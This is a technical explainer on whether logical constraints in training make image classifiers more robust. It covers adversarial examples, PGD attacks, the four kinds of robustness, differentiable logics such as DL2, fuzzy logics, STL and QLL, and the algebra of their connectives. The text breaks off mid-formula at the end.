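# Do logical constraints in training make classifiers more robust? Evidence from attacks and from formal verification

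## Small perturbations and the constraints meant to rule them out

Property-driven training is a family of methods for training a neural network to obey a stated rule as well as fit its training data. An engineer writes the rule as a logical formula, software translates the formula into a penalty that grows with the violation, and training reduces this penalty along with the prediction error. The rule that researchers have studied most is robustness, which requires that a change to the input too small to matter leave the output unchanged. According to Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, robustness gets this attention because it makes sense for almost any network, whatever its task, and because neural networks are notoriously fragile.

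"Robustness" can refer to several different properties, and a network can have one without another. Whether logical constraints make classifiers more robust therefore depends first on which property the word refers to.

### Classifiers, logits and probabilities

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The output is ten scores, one per digit.

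The raw scores are logits, and they can be any real numbers. Most classifiers pass them through a function named softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So do logits of 12, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change, but a rule about probabilities and the same rule about logits can have quite different consequences.

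### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that small additions to an input can produce large changes at a network's last layer. An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave to a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

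Their explanation is that networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights whose absolute values average 0.05. Raising each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1, and lowering each that has a negative weight by the same amount, increases the sum by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. That is easily enough to reorder a set of logits, even though each pixel has changed only slightly. For the same maximum change per pixel, the shift grows with the number of pixels, so high-dimensional inputs are easier to attack.

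On this account, a purely linear classifier should also be vulnerable, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it is. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of 3s and 7s before the attack and 99% after it, with no pixel changed by more than 0.25. A nonlinear network did little better, misclassifying 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence was not a sign that a prediction was correct.

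### The perturbation budget

To turn "slightly different" into something one can check, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change allowed to any input value. The allowed inputs around a clean image x then form the set

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

where ‖·‖∞ is the maximum norm, the largest absolute entry in a list. People call this set a ball, although its shape is a cube: every pixel may move by up to ε independently of the others. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of value 0.4 may end up anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A pixel of 0.95 may rise only to 1, if one also insists on valid images, as Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, do by intersecting the cube with the range of legal pixel values.

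Such a ball contains too many images to check one by one. With 8-bit pixels and ε = 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 values, so the ball around an MNIST digit contains more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images.

The maximum norm suits small changes spread over the whole picture, such as a shift in brightness, but works badly for a local blemish. Albarghouthi gives the example of a single white dot on a black background. One pixel goes from 0 to 1, so ε would have to be 1, which would also allow the all-black and all-white images. The Euclidean norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, handles the dot better because it lets a few pixels change a lot.

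Whether a perturbation budget is large or small depends on the dataset. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or background. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03. A budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can recover the label.

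### Searching the ball: projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and, in a single step, moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −ln pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the network assigns to the true class t. It is near 0 when pₜ is near 1 and grows as pₜ falls.

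Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

1. Start at the clean image or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is up.

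One round is xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss)), where Π is the projection. The attack is called projected gradient descent even though it increases the loss, because this is equivalent to descent on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and trained with 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

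PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, and the case for trusting it is experimental. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their runs used the cross-entropy loss. PGD can be run on any loss that has a gradient, including the penalty for breaking a logical rule, but how well it then searches depends on the gradients of that penalty.

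### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the network's current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated network. Formally, the procedure looks for weights θ that solve

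min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(θ, x′, t) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Danskin's theorem supports updating the weights with the gradient at the worst point found. Its assumptions do not quite hold here, because real networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily.

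Goodfellow and colleagues developed the first practical version of adversarial training. They trained a network on an equal mix of clean digits and digits altered by a one-step attack, which cut its error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, so they rarely produce images that are hard to classify.

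Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on a one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD did make networks resistant to it if they were big enough. The MNIST network trained this way kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 against the strongest attack tested. Very small networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although the same networks could learn the digits well from clean data.

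Property-driven training adopts this two-level structure. It keeps the ordinary prediction loss and adds a second term, in which the inner search looks for the point in the ball that most violates the stated rule.

### Four rules under one name

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, sorted the robustness rules in use into four types. Each sets a condition that the output must meet for every x′ within ε of the clean image x.

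*Classification robustness* requires the true class to keep the highest score. *Strong classification robustness* requires the true class's score to stay at or above a threshold η, regardless of the other scores. *Standard robustness* requires the whole output to stay within δ of its value on the clean image x. *Lipschitz robustness* requires the output to change by at most L times the distance between x and the perturbed image x′.

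| Constraint | Condition for every x′ in B(x, ε) | Extra number to choose | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | fₜ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every other class j | none | true label |
| Strong classification robustness | fₜ(x′) ≥ η | η | true label |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | δ | the network's output on x |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ | L | the network's output on x |

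The last column matters because standard and Lipschitz robustness do not depend on the true label. A network that classifies a 7 as a 9 throughout the ball can satisfy both. Casadio and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the prediction loss can then handle accuracy while the constraint loss handles stability, and the weights on the two terms keep their meaning.

In the extreme case, a network ignores its input and returns the same ten scores for every image. Its output never changes, so it satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0, but it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The small networks that collapsed under PGD training came close to this solution, even though their loss used the true label. Reports of how often a network satisfies standard robustness therefore need to include its accuracy.

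Classification robustness is also easier to set than Lipschitz robustness, because it requires choosing only ε. Lipschitz robustness requires a limit on how much the scores may change relative to the distance in pixels, and Casadio and colleagues admit that in most domains there is no natural value for that limit.

They also match each rule with a training method, pairing standard robustness with adversarial training. That match is loose, because the loss in adversarial training compares the output with the true label and has no term for the output on the clean image. If the largest cross-entropy anywhere in the ball is ℓ, then −ln pₜ ≤ ℓ throughout the ball, so the true class's probability pₜ is at least e^(−ℓ). This is strong classification robustness with η = e^(−ℓ). For any ℓ below ln 2, about 0.69, the true class keeps more than half of the probability and the label cannot change. However,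 PGD can only underestimate ℓ, so a low loss under attack does not establish the bound.

### Which rule implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because the input moves by at most ε inside the ball and so the output moves by at most εL. In their experiments, Casadio and colleagues used ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10. The output of a network that met the Lipschitz constraint would therefore change by at most 1, a bound ten times tighter than the one they set for standard robustness. If Lipschitz training did better in that study, some of the advantage may come from the stricter bound rather than the form of the constraint.

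The converse is false, because standard robustness allows the output to jump by the full δ between two almost identical images, so the ratio of output change to input change can be arbitrarily large. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, always have some finite L, but it may be too large to be useful.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5. If the true class has a probability of at least 0.52, the other classes share at most 0.48, so none of them can score higher. This argument no longer holds when η is 0.5 or lower. For example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the first class meets a threshold of 0.4, but the classifier predicts the second. Classification robustness does not imply the strong version either. Among ten classes, the true class can have the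 highest probability at 0.2 while the other nine have about 0.09 each, so the prediction is correct even though 0.2 is well below a threshold of 0.52.

When the threshold applies to logits, meeting it does not guarantee a correct prediction. With a threshold of 3, a true-class logit of 3.5 satisfies the constraint, but the network still misclassifies the image if another class has a logit of 5. Softmax over those two classes alone gives the true class a probability of about 0.18. No threshold fixes this, because a network can raise all its logits by the same amount without changing its predictions. A network that outputs 5 for every class on every image, for example, satisfies a threshold of 3 on the entire test set.

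Published work has used both versions under the same name. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) put thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6 on the true-class logit. They call classification robustness the stronger rule, because a bound on one logit "does not prevent label changes". Casadio and colleagues ranked the two rules the other way for probabilities. With logits, though, neither rule implies the other, because an input with a true-class logit of 0.2 and all other logits at −1 keeps its label but fails both thresholds.

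The earlier study has the same gap. Casadio and colleagues derived their ordering for softmax outputs, but the networks in their experiments returned raw scores clamped between −100 and 100, because the verifier could not handle softmax. They kept η at 0.52, which is very small on that scale, and the argument from probabilities gives no reason to expect that training for the threshold would protect the label.

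Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other either. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two images of a 7. The network gives the first a 7 with 85% probability. If a perturbation lowers that to 83%, both properties hold. If it lowers it to 45% and the label flips to 9, both fail for any reasonable δ. The second image is ambiguous and gets 51%. A perturbation that raises this to 91% keeps the label, so classification robustness holds, but the 40-point change violates standard robustness. A perturbation that lowers it to 49% satisfies standard robustness because the output barely changes, but it violates classification robustness because the label flips.

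They conclude from the ambiguous image that one should avoid both classification rules where possible, because a small perturbation perhaps should change the label of a doubtful 7. The argument is a good one for data with many borderline images. But they concede that most datasets assign one label per image, so it is reasonable to assume that images lie away from the boundary. Anyone who acts on the label alone will also care about the flip from 51% to 49%, which standard robustness allows.

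### When a small output change keeps the label

Standard robustness does protect a correct label if the network was sure enough to begin with. Let the margin be the probability of the true class on the clean image minus that of its nearest rival:

margin = pₜ(x) − max over j ≠ t of pⱼ(x)

Suppose standard robustness holds with the maximum norm on the outputs, so that no probability moves by more than δ. In the worst case the true class falls by δ and a rival rises by δ:

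pₜ(x′) − pⱼ(x′) ≥ (pₜ(x) − δ) − (pⱼ(x) + δ) ≥ margin − 2δ

The right-hand side is positive whenever the margin exceeds 2δ, and then no point in the ball has a different label.

Flinkow and colleagues chose δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.3 for MNIST in 2025. With this δ, the rule guarantees that an image keeps its label only if the margin between its top two probabilities exceeds 0.10. An image with probabilities 0.55 for the true class, 0.40 for a rival and 0.05 for the rest has a margin of 0.15. At worst, the rule allows 0.50 against 0.45, so the label survives. An image with 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 has a margin of 0.06. The rule allows 0.43 against 0.47, so the label can change. The rule also preserves a wrong label if its margin exceeds 0.10.

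A Lipschitz bound gives a counterpart to this condition. If the output changes by at most L times the input change, both measured in the maximum norm, the label is provably fixed for every perturbation budget ε below margin / (2L). *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states this as a special case of a result by Li and colleagues, in which the label is safe if 2^((p−1)/p) · L · ε is less than the margin, where p specifies the norm. The factor 2^((p−1)/p) approaches 2 as p goes to infinity, which gives the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, p = 2, the factor is √2, and *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives the matching condition, εL < margin/√2. The Euclidean factor is smaller because an output change of a given Euclidean length cannot lower one score and raise another by that full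 length at once.

With L = 10 and a margin of 4 between logits, every max-norm budget below 0.2 is safe. The safe budget depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Halving all the logits halves both, so the safe budget stays the same. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* says that small bounds on L guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, while large ones do not prove that any exist. The second claim is correct, but the first holds only for bounds that are small relative to the margin.

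### Rules about what the classes mean

Unlike the four robustness rules, which treat classes as interchangeable, a knowledge constraint uses what the classes mean. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) define one for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes and accessories. They group five classes as clothing (t-shirt, pullover, dress, coat, shirt) and three as footwear (sandal, sneaker, ankle boot). The constraint requires the true-class logit of a clothing item to exceed every footwear logit, and the true-class logit of a footwear item to exceed every clothing logit. It does not apply to trousers and bags, which belong to neither group.

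The same paper has a rule for photographs of dice. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network predicts which of the six faces are visible. Opposite faces are never visible together, so the network should predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. An older rule is for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. It concerns the combined probability of baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and makes mistaking a man for a boy preferable to mistaking him for a bicycle.

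Such rules can also apply to every point in the ball around an image, as Flinkow and colleagues apply theirs. A network that satisfies one of them throughout the ball is stable in a sense, but its label can still change. If a perturbed coat gets a logit of 4 for coat, 6 for shirt and 1 for each kind of footwear, the clothing rule holds but the label is wrong. Similarly, if a die shows 4, 5 and 6 and the network reports 1, 2 and 3, it satisfies the dice rule by reporting one face from each opposite pair, but every face is wrong. Classification robustness implies the clothing rule, since a coat logit above all others is above the footwear logits, but the clothing rule does not prevent confusions within a group.

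### Three claims to keep apart

A paper that reports improved robustness from logical constraints may mean that the trained network violates those constraints less often, that attacks meant to change the predicted label fail more often, or that a verifier can prove robustness for more images. Evidence for one of these findings is often weak evidence for the others.

The training directly aims to make the network break the rule less often. Using the MNIST settings above, Flinkow and colleagues attacked a normally trained network, and the attack failed to break standard robustness on only 0.49% of test images. After training with DL2, a logic designed to turn rules into losses, that share was 92.38%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. The experiment did not count how often an attack could change the label. If the outputs are probabilities, the margin argument applies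 only to correctly classified images that have a margin above 0.10 and on which the rule actually holds. A failed attack does not prove that the rule holds.

A network can also resist attacks on the label without satisfying the rule. Suppose the true-class logit drops from 12 to as low as 6 within the ball, while every other logit stays below 3. This violates standard robustness with δ = 1 by a wide margin. A study that scored the network on standard robustness alone would report a failure, even though no attack within the ball changes the label.

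Proof is the most demanding of the three, and a failed attack can be very far from a proof. Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST for classification robustness at ε = 0.2, using Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic that treats "and" as a minimum. A PGD attack using the same logic failed on 94.7% of test images, but the verifier proved the rule for none of the images it checked. It was inconclusive on only 0.4% of them, so nearly all had a counterexample that the attack had missed.

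A missing proof can also mean that the verifier ran out of time. For the networks trained with DL2 on the same task, it neither proved nor refuted the rule within its 30-second limit on 26.4% of images, and some of those images may well be robust. When the verifier does find a proof, the guarantee depends on the rule. A proof of classification robustness rules out every attack on that image within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. A proof of the clothing rule guarantees only that the network will not switch from classifying an image as a coat to classifying it as a shoe.

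## How a logical constraint becomes a training loss

At any one image, a rule such as "the true class keeps the highest score" is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a number that changes slightly when the weights change slightly. A differentiable logic provides one. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes such a logic as a syntax for writing rules together with an interpretation function that translates each rule into a loss. Two logics can share a syntax and still translate the same rule into very different losses. The difference affects the direction in which training moves the weights, and it also affects PGD, which searches for violations by increasing the same loss.

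### The training objective

To train a network f with weights θ, Flinkow and colleagues (2026) solve

min over θ of the average of [ P(f(x), t) + λ · max over x′ in B(x, ε) of C(f(x′), t) ]

where x is a clean training image and t is its label. P is the prediction loss, usually cross-entropy. C is the constraint loss, the number that the logic assigns to the rule, and λ sets its weight. Fischer and colleagues introduced this way of training in 2019 with DL2.

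The logic translates only the part of the rule that concerns a single perturbed image. The words "for every x′ in the ball" become the maximum in the formula, because a rule that holds at the worst point holds everywhere. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) notes that a fuzzy logic could express "for every" as a long chain of "and". The ball holds far too many images to compute that chain, so PGD searches for the worst image instead.

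One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of clean images and compute P.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD around each image, climbing C instead of the cross-entropy. Call the resulting image x*.
3. Compute C at x*.
4. Set λ by comparing the gradients of P and C.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers P + λC, treating x* as an ordinary fixed image.

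The 2026 experiments on MNIST used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, because ordinary PGD often fails when the step size is badly chosen. Each search took 20 steps with two restarts. Training went through the 60,000 images 100 times in batches of 512, for a total of nearly 12,000 weight updates, each with a new search.

The search in step 2 matters a great deal. In an earlier version of the 2024 study, the constraints applied only to images already in the training set and had little effect. Flinkow and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a shortage of training images that break the constraints.

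For step 4, the 2026 study used

λ = 0.5 · ‖gradient of P‖ / ‖gradient of C‖

where both gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The constraint term then always contributes a push half as long as that of the prediction loss, and multiplying C by 100 changes nothing. So when one compares logics, the size of the loss matters less than where it has a gradient at all. If C has a gradient on only a few images in a batch, those few supply the entire push. If it has a gradient on none, the formula divides by zero, and there is no constraint signal to rescale. The 2024 study balanced the losses with GradNorm, a method that learns the weights during training so that both tasks progress at similar rates. Its predecessor had relied on a grid search, which its authors came to regard as unfair to some of the logics.

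### Scoring a comparison

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image's true class a logit of 2.0 and the other two classes logits of 2.5 and 1.0. The constraint requires the true class's logit to be at least as high as each of the others. It consists of two comparisons, 2.5 ≤ 2.0 and 1.0 ≤ 2.0, joined by "and". The first fails by 0.5, and the second holds with a margin of 1.0.

DL2 gives a comparison a loss of zero if it is true and a positive loss if it is false, which grows with the size of the violation. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, which summarized DL2's rules in 2023, gives the loss for "x ≤ y" as max(x − y, 0), so the two comparisons have losses of 0.5 and 0.

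Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues tested in May 2026, keeps the whole difference x − y, so the comparisons score 0.5 and −1.0. A negative score means the comparison is true, and a more negative score means it holds by a larger margin.

The third scheme comes from robotics. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) wanted a reward for robots learning tasks written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions that must hold over time. Their scores have the opposite sign, y − x, so a positive score means true. The two comparisons score −0.5 and 1.0. Negating the final score turns it into a loss.

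Fuzzy logics express truth as a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and usually have no comparison of their own. The 2024 study gave them one:

truth of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|)

The first comparison then has a truth of 1 − 0.5/4.5, or about 0.89, and the second has a truth of 1. The loss is 1 minus the truth. This formula makes 21 ≤ 20 as false as 21,000 ≤ 20,000, which its designers wanted. It suits the probabilities in their experiments better than it suits logits, because adding 10 to all three logits raises the truth of the failed comparison from 0.89 to 0.98 without changing any prediction or probability.

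The range of values also determines how a logic can handle "not". STL and QLL flip the sign, and a fuzzy logic can use 1 minus the truth value. DL2 has no such operation, and *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) attributes this to DL2's range of 0 to infinity. A comparison that barely holds and one that holds by a wide margin both have a loss of 0 in DL2, so the loss doesn't show how badly the opposite comparison fails. DL2 therefore rewrites the rule before translating it. "Not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x", whose loss is max(y − x, 0) plus a small constant if x and y are equal.

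### Combining comparisons

The table gives the rest of the translation. In it, a and b are the scores of two parts of a rule, on each logic's own scale.

| Logic | Scale, true to false | a and b | a or b | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 to ∞ | a + b | a · b | (not a) or b |
| Gödel | 1 to 0 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 to 0 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
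| Product | 1 to 0 | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
| Yager, r > 0 | 1 to 0 | max(1 − ((1−a)ʳ + (1−b)ʳ)^(1/r), 0) | min((aʳ + bʳ)^(1/r), 1) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − ((1−b)ʳ − (1−a)ʳ)^(1/r) |
| STL, ν > 0 | ∞ to −∞ | weighted average, below | −((−a) and (−b)) | b − a |
| QLL, p > 0 | −∞ to ∞ | (1/p) · ln(exp(pa) + exp(pb)) | −(1/p) · ln(exp(−pa) + exp(−pb)) | b − a |

The STL measure does not define an implication, so its entry shows the one Flinkow and colleagues supplied in 2026. They also used DL2's comparison operator in place of its implication, and trained the fuzzy logics with the implications listed here. They did not train with QLL's second "and", which is plain addition.

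In DL2, the loss for the running example is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. In QLL with p = 1, it is ln(exp(0.5) + exp(−1.0)), or about 0.70. The parameter p controls how closely the loss matches the larger of the two scores. At p = 5, the loss is 0.50, almost exactly the worst violation.

For STL, let ρmin be the smallest score in the conjunction and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρmin)/ρmin. If ρmin is negative, the combined score is

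ρmin · Σ exp((1 + ν)rᵢ) / Σ exp(νrᵢ)

If ρmin is positive, the combined score is Σ ρᵢ exp(−νrᵢ) / Σ exp(−νrᵢ), and if ρmin is 0, the combined score is 0. A larger ν brings the combined score closer to the plain minimum. In the example, the scores −0.5 and 1.0 give r = 0 and r = −3. With ν = 1, the combined score is −0.5 · (1 + exp(−6))/(1 + exp(−3)), or about −0.48, so the loss is about 0.48.

All four fuzzy logics give the example the same truth, 0.89, because a fuzzy "and" leaves a score unchanged when the other score is 1. They differ only when both comparisons fail. Suppose the second rival's logit rises from 1.0 to 3.0, which gives its comparison a truth of 0.80. The combined truth is then 0.80 in Gödel logic, 0.77 in Yager logic with r = 2, 0.71 in product logic and 0.69 in Łukasiewicz logic. The two violations are 0.5 and 1.0. DL2 adds them to get 1.5, QLL gives 1.47, and STL gives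 0.85, which is between the two.

An "or" rule is easier to satisfy. If the true class must beat at least one rival, the original logits satisfy the rule. DL2 multiplies 0.5 by 0 and gets 0, each fuzzy logic gives a truth value of 1, and QLL gives about −1.20.

A network can satisfy "if A then B" by making B true or by making A false. One rule in the 2024 study requires dog to be at least as probable as frog whenever the probability of cat is at least some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the network gives cat 0.60, frog 0.10 and dog 0.05. DL2 turns the rule into "cat is below 0.5, or frog is at most dog", and the loss is (0.60 − 0.50) × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.005. The gradient pushes dog up and frog down, but it also pushes cat down. Once cat falls below 0.5, the loss is zero even if frog is still more probable than dog, because the network satisfies the rule vacuously.

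The 2024 study concluded the opposite about DL2, that its implication can't weaken the premise. But it analysed the formula b(1 − a), and DL2 doesn't translate "not" as 1 − a. Among fuzzy logics, the study favoured the Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + ab, where a is the premise and b is the conclusion. Its slope in b is a, so a true premise pushes the conclusion strongly towards true. Its slope in a is b − 1, so a false conclusion pushes the premise strongly towards false. Gödel's implication has no slope in a, so it can't push against the premise.

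### What happens once the rule holds

Raising the true class's logit from 2.0 to 3.0 puts it above both rivals' logits. The slopes in the table are the change in loss per unit increase in the true logit, so with a slope of −1, raising that logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.1.

| Translation of the rule | Loss at 2.0 | Slope at 2.0 | Loss at 3.0 | Slope at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
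| Fuzzy logics | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 0.48 | −0.83 | −0.57 | −1.41 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 0.70 | −1 | −0.30 | −1 |

When the network already satisfies the rule at a point, DL2 and the fuzzy logics have no gradient there. PGD needs that gradient to find other points in the ball where the network violates the rule, even though the weight update alone might not.

For example, shifting an image by an amount s in some direction might change the true class's lead over its only rival from 0.5 to 0.5 − 4s. With ε = 0.2, the rule fails for every allowed shift above 0.125. The DL2 loss is max(4s − 0.5, 0), which is flat around s = 0. PGD starts there and doesn't move because the gradient is zero. Step 3 of training then computes a constraint loss of 0 for the image, even though the network misclassifies a nearby copy of it. The QLL loss is 4s − 0.5, which has a slope of 4 everywhere, so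 PGD moves to s = 0.2. The rival leads by 0.3 there, and training can correct the mistake.

A random start helps only modestly. If PGD starts at a point chosen uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, it lands in the failing region 19% of the time. With 784 pixels the chance is usually far smaller, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. A random start is still essential for standard robustness, because the change in output is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so no logic provides a useful direction from there.

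A small gradient would hardly affect PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel and so takes the same step whether the slope is 4 or 0.0004. PGD stops only if the slope is exactly zero or so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

The same flat region can make a test too easy to pass. On the clothing rule, PGD maximising the DL2 loss failed to find violations for 99.8% of test images, while PGD maximising the QLL loss on the same networks failed for only 61.8%. Training could use different losses for the search and the weight update. Searching with QLL and penalising violations with DL2 would show how much of DL2's weakness comes from the search, but Flinkow and colleagues swapped the attack's loss only for testing.

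QLL translates strong classification robustness as δ − zₜ, where δ is the threshold and zₜ is the true-class logit. The gradient of this loss never fades and the loss has no lower limit, so a network can reduce it forever by raising all its logits equally, which leaves cross-entropy unchanged. The DL2 version, max(δ − zₜ, 0), is zero once zₜ reaches δ, so raising the logits further does not reduce it.

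### Shadow-lifting

Varnai and Dimarogonas describe a different loss of signal, which they call the shadowing problem. It occurs while a rule still fails. If "and" is computed as the minimum, the score depends only on the worst condition, so improving any other condition doesn't change it. Under Gödel logic, for example, "0.1 and 0.9" has the same truth value as "0.1 and 0.2".

Their remedy is a property called shadow-lifting. An "and" is shadow-lifting if, when all its conditions have the same nonzero score, its slope in each condition is positive, so that improving any one of them improves the whole. Addition in DL2 has this property, with a slope of 1 in each condition. The product has it too, because the slope of a · b in a is b. The minimum does not, and neither does the Łukasiewicz "and", which is flat at zero whenever a + b is below 1.

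The definition covers only equal scores, so an operation can satisfy it and still behave oddly when the scores differ. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that their own "and" must do so. With ν = 1, if one score stays at −1 while the other rises from −1, the combined score first climbs to about −0.83, then falls back towards −1. Beyond the peak, doing better on the second condition lowers the combined score. The running example, with scores of −0.5 and 1.0, is already past that peak. If the weaker rival's logit drops from 1.0 to 0.0, the true class beats it by more, but the STL loss rises from 0.48 to 0.50.

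QLL has a stronger property. The slopes of its "and" are

exp(pa) / (exp(pa) + exp(pb)) and exp(pb) / (exp(pa) + exp(pb))

Every condition gets a positive share of the gradient for all finite scores, and the shares add up to 1. The worst violation gets the largest share. In the example, with p = 1, the failed comparison gets 82% of the gradient and the one that holds gets 18%. At p = 5, the failed comparison gets 99.9%.

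Shadow-lifting is a property of the connective alone. DL2's addition has this property, but each comparison in the sum becomes constant once it is satisfied, so the translated rule can still lose its gradient.

### Three properties that cannot coexist

Three properties seem natural for "and". It should be idempotent, so that "A and A" scores the same as "A"; associative, so that the placement of brackets in a long conjunction doesn't change the score; and shadow-lifting, so that improving one part raises the score of the whole. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that no binary operation on the real numbers has all three.

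Suppose the operation A(a, b) is smooth, and let d₁ and d₂ be its slopes in a and b at the point (ρ, ρ).

- Associativity gives A(ρ, A(ρ, s)) = A(A(ρ, ρ), s). By idempotence, the right-hand side is A(ρ, s). So applying "ρ and …" twice has the same effect as applying it once.
- Taking the slope of both sides at s = ρ gives d₂ · d₂ = d₂. Shadow-lifting requires d₂ to be positive, so d₂ = 1. The same argument on the other side gives d₁ = 1.
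- Idempotence also means that raising both inputs by a small amount raises the result by the same amount, so d₁ + d₂ = 1. But 1 + 1 is not 1.

The 2024 study states the theorem as a conflict between associativity and shadow-lifting alone. That version is too strong, since ordinary addition has both properties, though it lacks idempotence.

| "And" used in training | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
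|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product, DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | within (ln 2)/p | yes | yes |

Each gap matters in practice. In DL2, writing a condition twice doubles its weight in the loss. In STL, combining three conditions all at once can give a different score from combining them two at a time, so "and" has to be applied to the whole list together. In QLL, "A and A" scores higher than "A" by (ln 2)/p, a difference of 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5.

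Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, checked these trade-offs for every logic in the table except QLL, using the proof assistant Rocq for many of the proofs. They filled gaps in the published proofs of shadow-lifting and found that no logic they examined had all the desirable algebraic, analytic and proof-theoretic properties.

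### Classification robustness in QLL is cross-entropy

The running example compared the true class only with its rivals. When Flinkow and colleagues wrote classification robustness in QLL, their formula compared the true class with every class, including itself. The extra comparison, zₜ ≤ zₜ, always holds and scores exactly 0, but including it turns the loss into a familiar one.

Their formula is

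⋀ over c of ( ŷ_c ⊸ ⋀ over i of ( y_c ⊸ y_i ) )

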